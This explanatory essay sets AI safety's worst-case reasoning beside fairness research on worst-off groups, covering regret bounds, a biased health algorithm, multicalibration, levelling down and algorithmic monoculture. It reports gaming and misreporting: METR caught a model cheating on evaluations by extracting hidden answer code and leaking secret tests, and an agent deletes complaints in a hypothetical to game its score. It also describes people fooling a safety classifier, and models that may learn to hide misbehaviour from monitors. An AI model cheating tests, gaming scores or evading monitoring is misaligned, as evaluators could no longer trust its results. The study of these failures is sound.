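The security expert Bruce Schneier has used the term "security mindset" for the habit of looking at a system and asking how someone could make it fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, took up the term in two dialogues in 2017. He contrasts it with "ordinary paranoia", in which a designer thinks of possible attacks and blocks them one by one. This protects the system only against attacks the designer has thought of. Yudkowsky wants a system whose safety follows from a short argument with as few assumptions as possible.

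Password storage is a standard example. A website that keeps its customers' passwords in an encrypted file has to assume that nobody will steal both the file and its key. It doesn't need this assumption if it stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled value from which a thief can't feasibly recover a strong password.

Yudkowsky thinks AI developers need the same attitude, because a capable AI searching for ways to reach a goal may find one that its developers never considered. The developers therefore can't take much comfort in being unable to think of anything that would go wrong. They need to give each strange failure a realistic probability, which is higher if something intelligent may be trying to bring the failure about, but they don't need to believe that the worst will happen.

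### When someone objects that a failure is far-fetched

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, thinks his colleagues assume the worst for several reasons and often confuse those reasons with one another. His essay "Worst-case thinking in AI alignment" (2021) lists them and gives different replies to someone who calls a feared failure far-fetched.

Yudkowsky's reason applies when something is optimizing against the people in charge. Suppose ten clever reviewers check the plans of an AI that is trying to get a harmful one past them. The AI will probably find one they miss. Shlegeris would agree with the objector that the harmful plan is very odd, but answer that a powerful process is selecting for such plans. The objector would then have to show that there is no such selection, or that harmful plans don't exist or are too hard to find.

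Sometimes a bad result is likely even though nobody is looking for one, because most of the possible results are bad. Some researchers fear that training will produce a misaligned AI because most of the systems it could produce are misaligned. Training doesn't select for dangerous systems, so if half of the systems it might find were aligned, there would be a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. If someone called this failure far-fetched, Shlegeris would disagree and argue about what share of the possible systems are misaligned.

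He admits that he confused these two reasons himself until shortly before he wrote the essay. The confusion matters in practice. Blocking nine of the ten ways a hostile AI could get past the reviewers achieves little, because the AI will use the tenth. But if developers could make training ten times less likely to produce a dangerous system, they would cut the risk to about a tenth.

Cryptographers often assume the worst for another reason, convenience. They assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though most messages interest nobody, because a method that works under this assumption also works under milder ones. A researcher who reasons this way can admit that the scenario is unlikely and still work on it, because a solution would hold whatever the facts turn out to be and she hasn't yet seen a good argument that her assumption makes the problem unsolvable.

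People can also choose bad scenarios because their work would make the most difference there. Shlegeris supposes that the chance of success P follows a logistic curve, which depends on how far progress in alignment exceeds the difficulty of the problem:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{progress}-\text{difficulty})}}$$

The slope of this curve is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.01 when P is 1% or 99%. A little more progress therefore helps about 25 times as much at 50% as at 1% or 99%. Somebody who expects things to go well should work on scenarios worse than she expects, and she can give the objector this reason. But by the same argument, somebody who thinks disaster is likely should work on scenarios better than she expects. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, added in the comments that the choice also depends on what other people are working on. If they are all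 working on the 50% scenarios, a newcomer may do more good elsewhere.

Shlegeris also describes plans that fail if any one of many unlikely things goes wrong. He doesn't expect a terrorist to join an AI's data-labeling team and poison the training data, but he thinks there may be a hundred dangers about as plausible as this one, so it is worth somebody's time to remove even though it probably won't come up. One commenter had worked at a mortgage company whose software relied on a dozen outside services, each of which worked at least 95% of the time. If each worked exactly 95% of the time and they failed independently, all twelve would be working only 54% of the time.

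The last reason on the list, which Shlegeris credits to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, is that people are generally too optimistic about their plans. Shlegeris doesn't respond to this reason specifically in the essay, but the obvious response is to look at how similar plans turned out.

Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested distinguishing when to believe that things will go badly from when to work on the cases where they do. For example, cryptographers sensibly design systems as if someone were eavesdropping on every line, even though this is unlikely to be true.

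### Low stakes and high stakes

Good average performance is still enough in many situations, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has tried to define which ones. In *low stakes alignment*, he calls a situation low-stakes if any small number of decisions matters very little. People then care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If conditions change, the system does badly for a while, but it learns from the new cases and recovers before it has done much damage.

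The formal version uses the greatest difference ρ that one decision can make, the number of decisions k that pass before retraining takes effect, and the total number of decisions T. The aim is for the system to fall short of an aligned one by a total of at most about

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Suppose a bank's payment software can lose at most $100 on any payment, and corrections take effect after ten payments. Leaving out a constant factor, the bound over a million payments is $1 million, or $1 a payment. Over 100 million payments it is $10 million, or 10 cents a payment. But if the software could lose $10 million on a single payment, the bound over those 100 million payments would be $1 trillion, too large to be reassuring.

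A bound of this kind has been proved for the usual training method, but the proof doesn't apply to neural networks. Christiano expects something similar to hold for them and says the experiments he knows of are broadly consistent with this. Even when the stakes are low, people who can't tell whether the system's decisions are good will train it towards the wrong thing, and matters can get worse over thousands of small steps without any sudden disaster. One later reader called the low-stakes half of the problem mostly solved, but this was a personal judgement and the reader didn't expect a formal proof.

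Christiano calls the other half "handling catastrophes". In a high-stakes situation, one failure can do irreversible damage, so there may be no chance to retrain. Daniel Ziegler led a team on this problem at Redwood Research. In Filan's interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022), he says that a very intelligent system with any influence on the world could probably cause an irreversible catastrophe in a few actions, if it wanted to.

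His team tested the idea on a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. A language model continued fan-fiction stories, and a second model, a classifier, rejected continuations in which someone suffered a new injury. The team's paper, *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), reports that filtering with the first version of the classifier cut the rate of injuries on ordinary stories from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Yet a contractor trying to fool that classifier needed only about 20 minutes to find a passage that worked. After the researchers retrained it on such passages, finding one took 44 minutes.

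Retraining made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, and Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing". The team later tried simpler tasks for several months, then stopped for lack of progress. A failure rate of one in 33,000, though excellent for most software, would have meant little against a determined opponent, since the contractors took only 20 minutes to find a failure.

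The distinction also explains a disagreement about AI systems that help train or check other AI systems. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* predicts that the main system will exploit weaknesses in these helpers, causing many alignment plans to fail. Some other safety researchers think this matters much less when the stakes are low, because developers can add each case where the main system fools its helper to the helper's training data. On this view, a weak helper mostly means that developers need more data. This is a good answer as long as each trick does little harm and somebody notices it.

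### Does assuming the worst make the problem impossible?

Steinhardt's main objection to Shlegeris's essay was that most worst-case assumptions make the alignment problem impossible to solve. He wasn't against such assumptions in principle, since his doctoral thesis was about them, but he expected that many assumptions based on evidence would still hold for very advanced AI, and that researchers who refused to use them would make their work much harder. He thought nobody could make a language model fully robust with the techniques then available, and that even a fairly restricted attacker would defeat any defence that kept good accuracy on ordinary text. He still supported Redwood's project for what the team would learn.

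Another commenter had argued that the worst case is often much easier to think about than realistic cases, and that proofs about averages are usually harder to find. Steinhardt answered with the no-free-lunch theorems, which rule out any useful guarantee of accuracy on every conceivable problem. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that a search algorithm's advantage on one class of problems is offset by worse performance on another.

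David Dalrymple read the no free lunch theorems in nearly the opposite way. AISafety.info's *what are the no free lunch theorems* quotes him as saying that they make the worst case "so easy it's trivial". If no method can do well in the worst case, trying every possibility in turn is as good as any other method, and the interesting work begins with averages. Steinhardt replied in *All of jsteinhardt's Comments + Replies* that the best worst-case solution may be easy to find and still be far too bad to use. Dalrymple agreed that the best worst case is usually easier to find than the best average, but that making the worst case good enough is harder, and typically impossible in machine learning. Shlegeris's cryptographer needs a solution that is good enough, so this supports Steinhardt's view.

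A better reply is to ask for a weaker guarantee. One commenter noted that a learner can't guarantee good predictions in the worst case but can guarantee low regret, which is the difference between its total loss and that of the best option in hindsight. Suppose a learner picks one of ten weather forecasters to follow each day, using a standard method called Hedge that favors those who have done well so far. Over 10,000 days, the learner can expect to make at most about 107 more mistakes than the best forecaster, even if an opponent chooses the weather to cause as much trouble as possible. If all ten forecasters predict badly, the learner will too. The same commenter hoped that it might be similarly reasonable to ask that a robot not deliberately murder its owner, even in the worst case, though it wasn't yet clear that anyone could build such a robot.

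Steinhardt did not object to assuming the worst about one part of a problem, and had tried it in a paper that made a few statistical assumptions and allowed the worst everywhere else. By his own account, the assumptions were unrealistic and the method was far too brittle in practice. Cryptographers have done better with the same approach. They allow the attacker any strategy and full knowledge of the system, but they limit his computing power and draw the key at random where he can't see it. AI developers would have to find similar limits that hold for a capable AI, and they can't simply assume that there is something it will never learn.

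## The case for looking at the worst-off group

A bank's software can fail the same customers every day without anyone attacking it. Suppose that 1% of the customers write in a minority language. One model misreads 4% of the messages from each group, while another misreads 3% of the majority's messages and all of the minority's. The second model's average error rate is 0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 100% = 3.97%, slightly below the first model's 4%, so an engineer who compares only the averages should prefer the second.

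Fairness researchers think this ranking is badly wrong because a small improvement for 99 customers has outweighed shutting out the hundredth. The improvement does nothing for her, and her rent is still unpaid.

Optimizing an average also affects which groups an algorithm learns to predict well. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) describes a lender whose learning algorithm is trained to maximize returns. In a poor community where few people can repay a mortgage, identifying the good borrowers would add little to those returns, so the algorithm might assign everyone there the same low probability of repaying. The people who could have repaid then get no loans, and the community becomes even less represented among borrowers.

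The usual first step is disaggregated evaluation, which means reporting a system's performance separately for each group. This doesn't lose the average, since readers can still calculate it from the group results and each group's share of the total. The harder questions are what to measure, which groups to list and what to do about the gaps between them.

### A health algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

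American health systems use commercial algorithms to pick out patients with complex illnesses for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one, using the records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at a large hospital. Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score. At the score where the hospital began automatically referring patients for extra help, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8.

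The developers had trained the algorithm to predict how much a patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care they needed. But hospitals spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on equally sick White ones, because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting this disparity would raise the Black share of patients picked for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

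Splitting the algorithm's test results by race would not have revealed the problem. At any given score, Black and White patients went on to cost about the same, so the algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both. The researchers found the harm by comparing the scores with illness, which the loss had left out. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes ethics researchers as asking whose interests an objective represents. In this case the objective was to predict cost, which matters most to whoever pays for the care.

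The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of cost and health. The researchers measured bias as the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients compared with white patients who had the same score, and by that measure the new version removed 84% of it.

Language models raise a similar problem. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency-department cases, half of them real. The models saw each case 32 times, once with no social description of the patient and 31 times with different ones. The medical details stayed the same, so differences in illness can't explain differences in the advice. Models recommended advanced scans such as MRI significantly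 more often for patients described as having a high income, and often recommended basic tests or none for those described as having a low or middle income. For some patients described as LGBTQIA+, they recommended a mental health assessment six to seven times as often as was medically justified.

For those last patients, the error was too much care of the wrong kind, which a single accuracy figure per group wouldn't show. The study is limited because its models are older than today's and nobody checked whether doctors would have followed the advice.

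### Five women against General Motors

The best-known argument about which groups to examine comes from law. *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (Crenshaw, 1989) discusses a case in which five Black women sued General Motors over layoffs. The company had laid off workers by seniority, newest first. According to Crenshaw, it had hired no Black women before 1964, and all those it hired after 1970 lost their jobs.

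The court refused to let the women sue as Black women and decided against them without a full trial. General Motors had hired women before 1964, though they were white, so the court saw no sex discrimination for the seniority system to continue. As for race, the court thought the women should join another lawsuit, whose plaintiffs included Black men.

Crenshaw, a legal scholar, called this way of thinking a "single-axis framework" because it treats race and sex as separate categories and overlooks Black women. Her alternative, intersectionality, is the idea that people who belong to two disadvantaged groups can face a disadvantage that neither group faces as a whole. That possibility is a reason to split test results by combinations of attributes as well as by each attribute alone. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru did this for commercial face-analysis software in *Gender Shades* (2018).

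A report can miss a lot if it doesn't look at the worst-off group. Suppose a bank's fraud detector sometimes freezes the accounts of honest customers. The table shows how many of 10,000 honest customers have their accounts frozen.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 60 of 900 (6.7%) | 40 of 100 (**40%**) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| White | 480 of 4,500 (10.7%) | 420 of 4,500 (9.3%) | 900 of 9,000 (10%) |
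| All | 540 of 5,400 (10%) | 460 of 4,600 (10%) | 1,000 of 10,000 (10%) |

The detector freezes the accounts of exactly 10% of men, 10% of women, 10% of Black customers and 10% of white customers, but it freezes the accounts of 40% of Black women.

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. In its example, a classifier approves all Black men and white women and nobody else, so it approves half of each race and half of each sex. The problem can also arise by accident. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that common methods for making classifiers fair often produce ones that pass tests on one attribute at a time but treat some combinations of attributes very unequally.

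### Too many groups to check

Twenty yes-or-no attributes give more than a million combinations, and some will contain nobody. An auditor also cannot demand good results for every conceivable group because, as Kearns and colleagues point out, the people a classifier gets wrong are a group too, and its error rate on them is 100%. The auditor therefore has to decide in advance which kinds of description can define a group, such as combinations of race, sex and age.

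Kearns and colleagues proved that searching for a badly treated group is equivalent to a learning problem in which an auditor tries to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If some rule predicts them better than the overall rate does, that rule (or its opposite) describes a group that the classifier treats differently. Under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always find such a rule, but ordinary learning methods often find one, much as the simplex method is fast on problems that arise in practice. On a dataset about communities and crime, with 18 protected attributes, the researchers trained classifiers that kept false alarm rates roughly equal across a very large family of groups and still made useful predictions.

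Their definition of fairness has a gap that matters a great deal to small groups. It multiplies a group's share of the population, α, by the difference β between the group's rate and the overall rate, and requires

$$\alpha\,\beta \le \gamma$$

for every group on the list, where γ is a tolerance that the auditor chooses. In the fraud example, Black women are 1% of the honest customers and their rate is 30 points too high, so the product is 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. A group that makes up half of the customers and has a rate just one point too high scores 0.005, which counts as the worse violation. The average's indifference to small groups has returned.

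The weighting has a good statistical reason, since a random test includes so few people from a small group. If it included ten Black women and the detector froze four of their accounts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Reporting the worst of many small groups also exaggerates the problem. If 100 separate groups of 50 people all have a true error rate of 10%, there is a 92% chance that at least one will have a measured rate of 20% or more by luck. An auditor who finds such a group needs to repeat the test on new people from that group before announcing anything. The auditor could also collect extra cases from small groups from the start instead of relying on a random sample.

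### Accurate predictions for every group

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues studied predicted probabilities rather than yes-or-no decisions. A predictor is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 70% chance of repaying a loan, about 70% repay, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration for one large group is a weak requirement. A lender could give every member of a community the community's average chance of repaying and be perfectly calibrated, yet still turn away the community's best borrowers.

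Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore proposed multicalibration, which requires calibration on every group in a large family C. Take a group S in the family and a predicted probability v, and let S_v be the members of S who receive that prediction. If p* is a person's true probability, the requirement is roughly

$$\big|\,v-\mathbb{E}_{i\in S_v}[p_i^*]\,\big|\le \alpha \qquad \text{for every } S\in C \text{ and every } v$$

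Here α is the largest error allowed. The family might contain every group that an auditor can define by combining four attributes, or by using a small decision tree. The groups can overlap and need not involve race or sex.

The training procedure repeatedly finds a group on which the predictions are off and corrects them. Say the predictor gives 1,000 applicants a 60% chance of repaying, but 80% of the 300 who are young and self-employed repay. The procedure raises the prediction for those 300 to 80%, which lowers their average squared error by 0.2², or 0.04. Because squared error can't fall below zero, the corrections must eventually stop. Each correction also makes the predictions more accurate, which is why multicalibration sacrifices almost no overall accuracy.

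Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved a bound in which the number of training examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the number of examples. Halving the size of the smallest group, however, multiplies that number by about 2.8, and the guarantee doesn't cover groups below the minimum size.

Multicalibration also doesn't correct a badly chosen target. Even if the health algorithm had predicted costs perfectly for every group, Black patients would still have had to be sicker to get help. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that their method doesn't address unfair data, and they accept that some situations may call for preferential treatment.

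They argue against requiring equal error rates everywhere. In their example, a forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, so the forecasts match how often it rained in each city. But the mayor of A can complain that her city's sunny days were given an 80% chance of rain, while B's were given only 20%. If the forecaster can't tell in advance which days will be sunny, he can satisfy her only by giving both cities the same forecast on average, which would make the forecasts worse.

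### Levelling down

The mayor complained about the gap between the two groups' error rates, which can be closed by lowering the higher rate or raising the lower one. Among the bank's four payment models, B makes errors on 4% of majority messages and 5% of minority messages, while D makes errors on 7% of both. Minimizing the gap means choosing D, even though both groups would get more errors than with B.

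The levelling-down objection is that if equality is all that matters, making the better-off worse off is an improvement even when it helps nobody. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces this objection to Derek Parfit. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue that machine-learning researchers have been levelling down by default, mostly without noticing.

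Requiring a system to be equal across groups and as accurate as possible can make it worse for one group. Suppose a screening system catches 80% of future cancers among white patients and 60% among Black patients, and the groups are equally large. Its developers have to close the gap while losing as little accuracy as possible. They first change the least certain predictions, because those changes reduce accuracy least, and each further change reduces it more. If the loss in each group grows with the square of the number of percentage points moved, raising the Black patients' rate by 20 points loses 20² = 400 units of accuracy. Raising it by 10 points and lowering the white patients' rate by 10 loses only 10² + 10² = 200, so the developers choose that option. The system then misses ten more cancers in every hundred among white patients than it did before, and catches ten fewer in every hundred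 among Black patients than it would have if their rate had been raised to 80%.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the example code of two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, on standard income and credit datasets. In the examples they report, the software closed the gap between groups by raising the disadvantaged group's rate and lowering the advantaged group's. They also cite a computer vision study by Dominik Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods lowered the average detection rate for every group. Such losses tend to be hard to see in published results, because researchers often report only the gap and leave out each group's rate.

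Levelling down has also occurred outside the laboratory. In 2022 Meta settled a discrimination case with the US Department of Justice by agreeing to even out who sees housing advertisements. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements, one with Meta's correction and one without. The correction worked by the settlement's standard, bringing racial imbalance below 10% in all 18 pairs that tested for it. But the corrected advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost about 12% more. The researchers also examined a hair-product advertisement by group, and both groups saw less of it with the correction in four of six comparisons.

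Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertising budget instead, which reached more people in every group than Meta's correction did, at a lower cost. Their test was small, with $20 spent on each advertisement, and the two versions in a pair went to different audiences, so competition from other advertisers may explain part of the difference. Still, balance evidently did not require the losses. The settlement also measured balance by views rather than people, so showing an advertisement once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have counted as equal treatment of the sexes.

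Few philosophers think equality is the only thing that matters, and levelling down can sometimes serve another purpose. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an American county that stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry. Gay and lesbian residents understood this as support. A developer might similarly hold back a model that works well only for the majority, to make the company fix it. This tactic needs a plan for what comes next, and there is no such plan when a toolkit quietly lowers the cancer detection rate for some patients.

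### Raising the lowest group

The objection applies to rules that minimize the first of these quantities, but not to rules that minimize the second:

$$\max_g R_g-\min_g R_g \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_g R_g$$

Raising the best-served group's loss shrinks the gap between groups, but it doesn't lower the highest group loss, which falls only when the worst-off group does better. If the bank minimized the highest group loss, it would choose B over D. Group DRO also minimizes the highest group loss, by concentrating training on whichever listed group currently does worst.

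The rule still allows pointless harm. If two groups have error rates of 5% and 15%, raising the first to 15% leaves the highest rate unchanged, so the rule ranks the two situations equally. It needs a tie-breaker, such as choosing the lower average error when the worst-off group fares equally well. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* suggests another safeguard, requiring equality while leaving no group worse off than it would have been without a fairness rule.

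Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting minimum rates for every group. A hospital might require its system to catch at least 75% of cancers in each group, and lowering the detection rate for a group that already does better would not help it meet that target. On census data, this approach raised the rate of favourable decisions for women to the men's level without lowering the men's. It usually reduced accuracy more than simply equalizing the rates did, because it required changing predictions that the software had made with higher confidence. In cancer screening, that would mean more healthy people getting unnecessary scans.

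Scans and hospital places are limited, so giving more of them to Black patients means giving fewer to White patients. Correcting the health algorithm, for example, would have given some White patients' places to sicker Black patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this kind of loss when another group can't gain without it.

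## Two reasons to expect the worst: optimization pressure and structural disadvantage

AI safety researchers and fairness researchers agree that a good average can hide serious failures, but they give different reasons for expecting those failures. Safety researchers mostly worry about optimization pressure. An attacker, a training procedure or a capable AI agent may search through a huge number of options and pick whichever scores highest, however rare it is. Fairness researchers mostly worry about structural disadvantage, meaning lasting social arrangements that make many systems likely to serve the same people badly. Anyone fixing a system needs to know which of the two is causing its failures, because a remedy for one often does nothing about the other.

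### Searching for a rare option

Suppose a bank scores an AI agent on how few customer complaints are still open at the end of the day. One possible plan in a million deletes complaints from the database instead of resolving them. Anyone who drew 1,000 plans at random would find a harmful one only about 0.1% of the time. But if the agent examines ten million plans, the chance that at least one of them is harmful is

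$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000{,}000}\approx 99.995\%$$

Deleting every complaint leaves none open, so this harmful plan gets the best possible score and the agent picks it. An agent that chose its plan at random would pick it on only one day in a million.

The same arithmetic supports Shlegeris's point that blocking most of a hostile AI's options achieves little. If the bank blocks nine out of ten harmful plans, the chance that 1,000 random draws include one falls to 0.01%, a tenth of what it was. The search over ten million plans still has a 63% chance of finding one, and a search over 100 million is as likely to find one as the search over ten million was before the blocking.

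The argument also assumes that the harmful plan scores well. If the bank's score heavily penalized deleted records, the agent would discard the plan, and a longer search would make the harm less likely. So a sceptic can accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion by arguing that developers can write scores that penalize harm. Safety researchers reply that a score almost never matches what people want in every case, and that a strong search tends to select plans on which the two differ.

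One recent test supports them. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

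METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, because it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so 270 hours is far beyond what METR can reliably measure with them.

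METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believes the model is not far ahead of its best competitors, so the highest figure probably reflects loopholes more than ability. The test doesn't measure how rare the loopholes were among everything the model could have tried. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how much a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the published post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

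METR found the open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because training might have taught the model to avoid detection. Developers who keep changing a model until their monitoring finds no problems are selecting for models that pass monitoring, which may behave well or may be good at hiding what they do.

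### Rare failures without a search

Heavy use alone also produces rare failures. If a language model answers ten million queries, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is again about 99.995%. But nothing selects for harmful answers here, so they still make up about one answer in a million. The bank's agent, by contrast, chose a one-in-a-million plan nearly every day.

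Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to predict such failures from a small test. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal one time and dangerous instructions the next. The researchers call the chance that query i gets the unwanted output its elicitation probability, pᵢ. If people send n queries and get one answer to each, the chance of at least one unwanted output is

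$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

Most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a small test may not include any of those. Jones and colleagues found that the highest probabilities tend to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Suppose the riskiest 1% of queries in a test work at least once in 10⁴ attempts, and the riskiest 0.1% at least once in 10³. The exponent has dropped from 4 to 3, so it is now three-quarters of what it was. If every further tenfold increase in queries has the same effect, the exponent drops to 2.25 and then to about 1.69. The most dangerous query in 100,000 would then work about once in 49 attempts, even though nobody had tested a query nearly that dangerous. (The real method fits a line to the ten highest results.)

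The researchers tested this on queries asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used at most 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among up to 90,000. Their predictions were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test queries and so relied more on typical ones, gave predictions that were too low 72% of the time. They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is likely to work.

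These forecasts assume that the queries after release resemble those in the test. An attacker who learns from each refusal breaks that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not study such attackers. Developers can instead search for failures themselves before release. But as the researchers point out, developers may find failures too rare to matter in practice, or search among the wrong queries and miss the failures that do matter.

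### How a small gap between groups grows

Fairness researchers expect failures to fall on the same people even if nobody is searching and the system isn't especially widely used. Hashimoto and colleagues have a simple model of how this can happen. A company retrains its system in rounds on data from its current users, and users whom the system serves badly are more likely to leave. If λ is the expected number of users in group k in round t, then

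$$\lambda_k^{(t+1)}=\lambda_k^{(t)}\,\nu(R_k)+b_k$$

Here R_k is the group's average loss, ν is the fraction of users who keep using the system at that loss, and b_k is the number of newcomers. When a group shrinks, it contributes less to the average that the company minimizes, so the next version of the system serves it worse and more of its members leave.

Their simplest example has two groups of users and a single setting, such as the speed of an app that reads text aloud. One group wants the speed at −1 and the other wants it at 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the actual speed and the one they want. The company sets the speed to the average of what its current users want. When the groups are equal in size, it chooses 0, everyone has a loss of 1, and about 37% of each group stays from one round to the next while equal numbers of newcomers join each group.

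Suppose that by chance 51% of users prefer the slower speed. The setting moves to −0.02, which suits them slightly better, so slightly more of them stay. Their share grows to 51.1% in the next round, to about 57% after 20 rounds and to just over 80% after 40. Eventually the app suits only them, even though the system started out fair and equal numbers from each group kept signing up.

In this example, chance decides which group loses. In real life the disadvantage is structural, because speakers of a minority accent start with a small share of the data at every company and so lose each time.

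The evidence that people behave this way is limited. Hashimoto and colleagues paid people to copy tweets with different versions of an autocomplete system, then asked whether they would keep using the system. With ordinary training, about 70% of those who copied tweets in African-American English said yes. With a method that gives more weight to cases with high loss, about 85% did. The researchers simulated the later rounds from these answers, and many of these participants may not have written that way themselves. The model also applies only to people who can leave. A hospital patient usually can't, so her records stay in the data, but she may keep getting bad care.

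### Ten systems that reject the same person

People who can leave one system may find that the next fails them too. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants, and applicants apply to all ten. The table compares programs that err independently with programs that all make the same errors.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average rejections per applicant | 1 | 1 |
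| Applicants with no rejections | 35% | 90% |
| Applicants with at least one rejection | 65% | 10% |
| Applicants rejected everywhere | **1 in 10 billion** | **1 in 10** |

An engineer who checked each employer's software separately would find the same error rate in both columns, and would see the difference only by tracking individual applicants across employers.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, use "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. They prove that this can make decisions worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any alternative for each decision-maker alone.

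The applicants have a separate complaint if every company uses the same software. Suppose the software has learned from a quirk in its data to reject CVs in a certain font. If only one company used it, a rejected applicant could apply elsewhere. When every company uses it, the same arbitrary rule does far more harm because she is rejected everywhere. People who like that font needn't belong to any particular race or sex, so the software could pass every group test and still shut them out. Even a sensible rule can do great harm when everyone uses it, though then there is at least a reason for each rejection.

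Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom all k systems fail by the share one would expect if the failures were independent:

$$H=\frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k}P(\text{system } i \text{ fails})}$$

An H of 1 means that people are failed everywhere no more often than they would be by chance. H is 1 in the table's left column and a billion in the right.

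The researchers then tested whether sharing data or models raises H. They used US census records to train three models that predict people's employment, income and health insurance, either on the same people's records or on different people's. The error rates were nearly identical, but sharing records usually, though not always, increased the number of people whom all three models got wrong. Sharing a large pretrained model had mixed effects. With celebrity photographs, models trained from scratch had the most failures in common, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

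They also found that H was close to 1 for racial groups but consistently higher for individuals. An auditor who compares only groups could therefore miss people whom every system fails.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real hiring. It uses records of about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used software from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and pymetrics compared their play with that of the employer's own staff. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten. If the ten decisions had been independent, each with the average negative rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 0.016%.

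That comparison is rough, since people who keep being rejected probably keep applying. So the researchers also calculated what would have happened if every applicant had applied to every position, and found that each would have received at least one positive recommendation. Under more realistic assumptions, applicants would need to send 25 applications to reduce the risk of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent. In an earlier study of 108 large American firms, where most of the hiring decisions presumably involved people, the pattern of rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

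A negative recommendation from pymetrics usually meant rejection, but the researchers didn't test whether those recommendations were mistaken. Rejection by every employer can be reasonable, as when law firms turn down someone who hasn't passed the bar exam. H can show that the same people are repeatedly rejected, but finding out whether they should have been requires further investigation.

### When both explanations apply, or neither does

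Optimization can also create a structural disadvantage. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose between pairs of invented job applicants, both before and after post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and give better answers. Post-training made the models better at matching applicants' skills to the job and also made their choices more alike. The share of applicants whom all ten models rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

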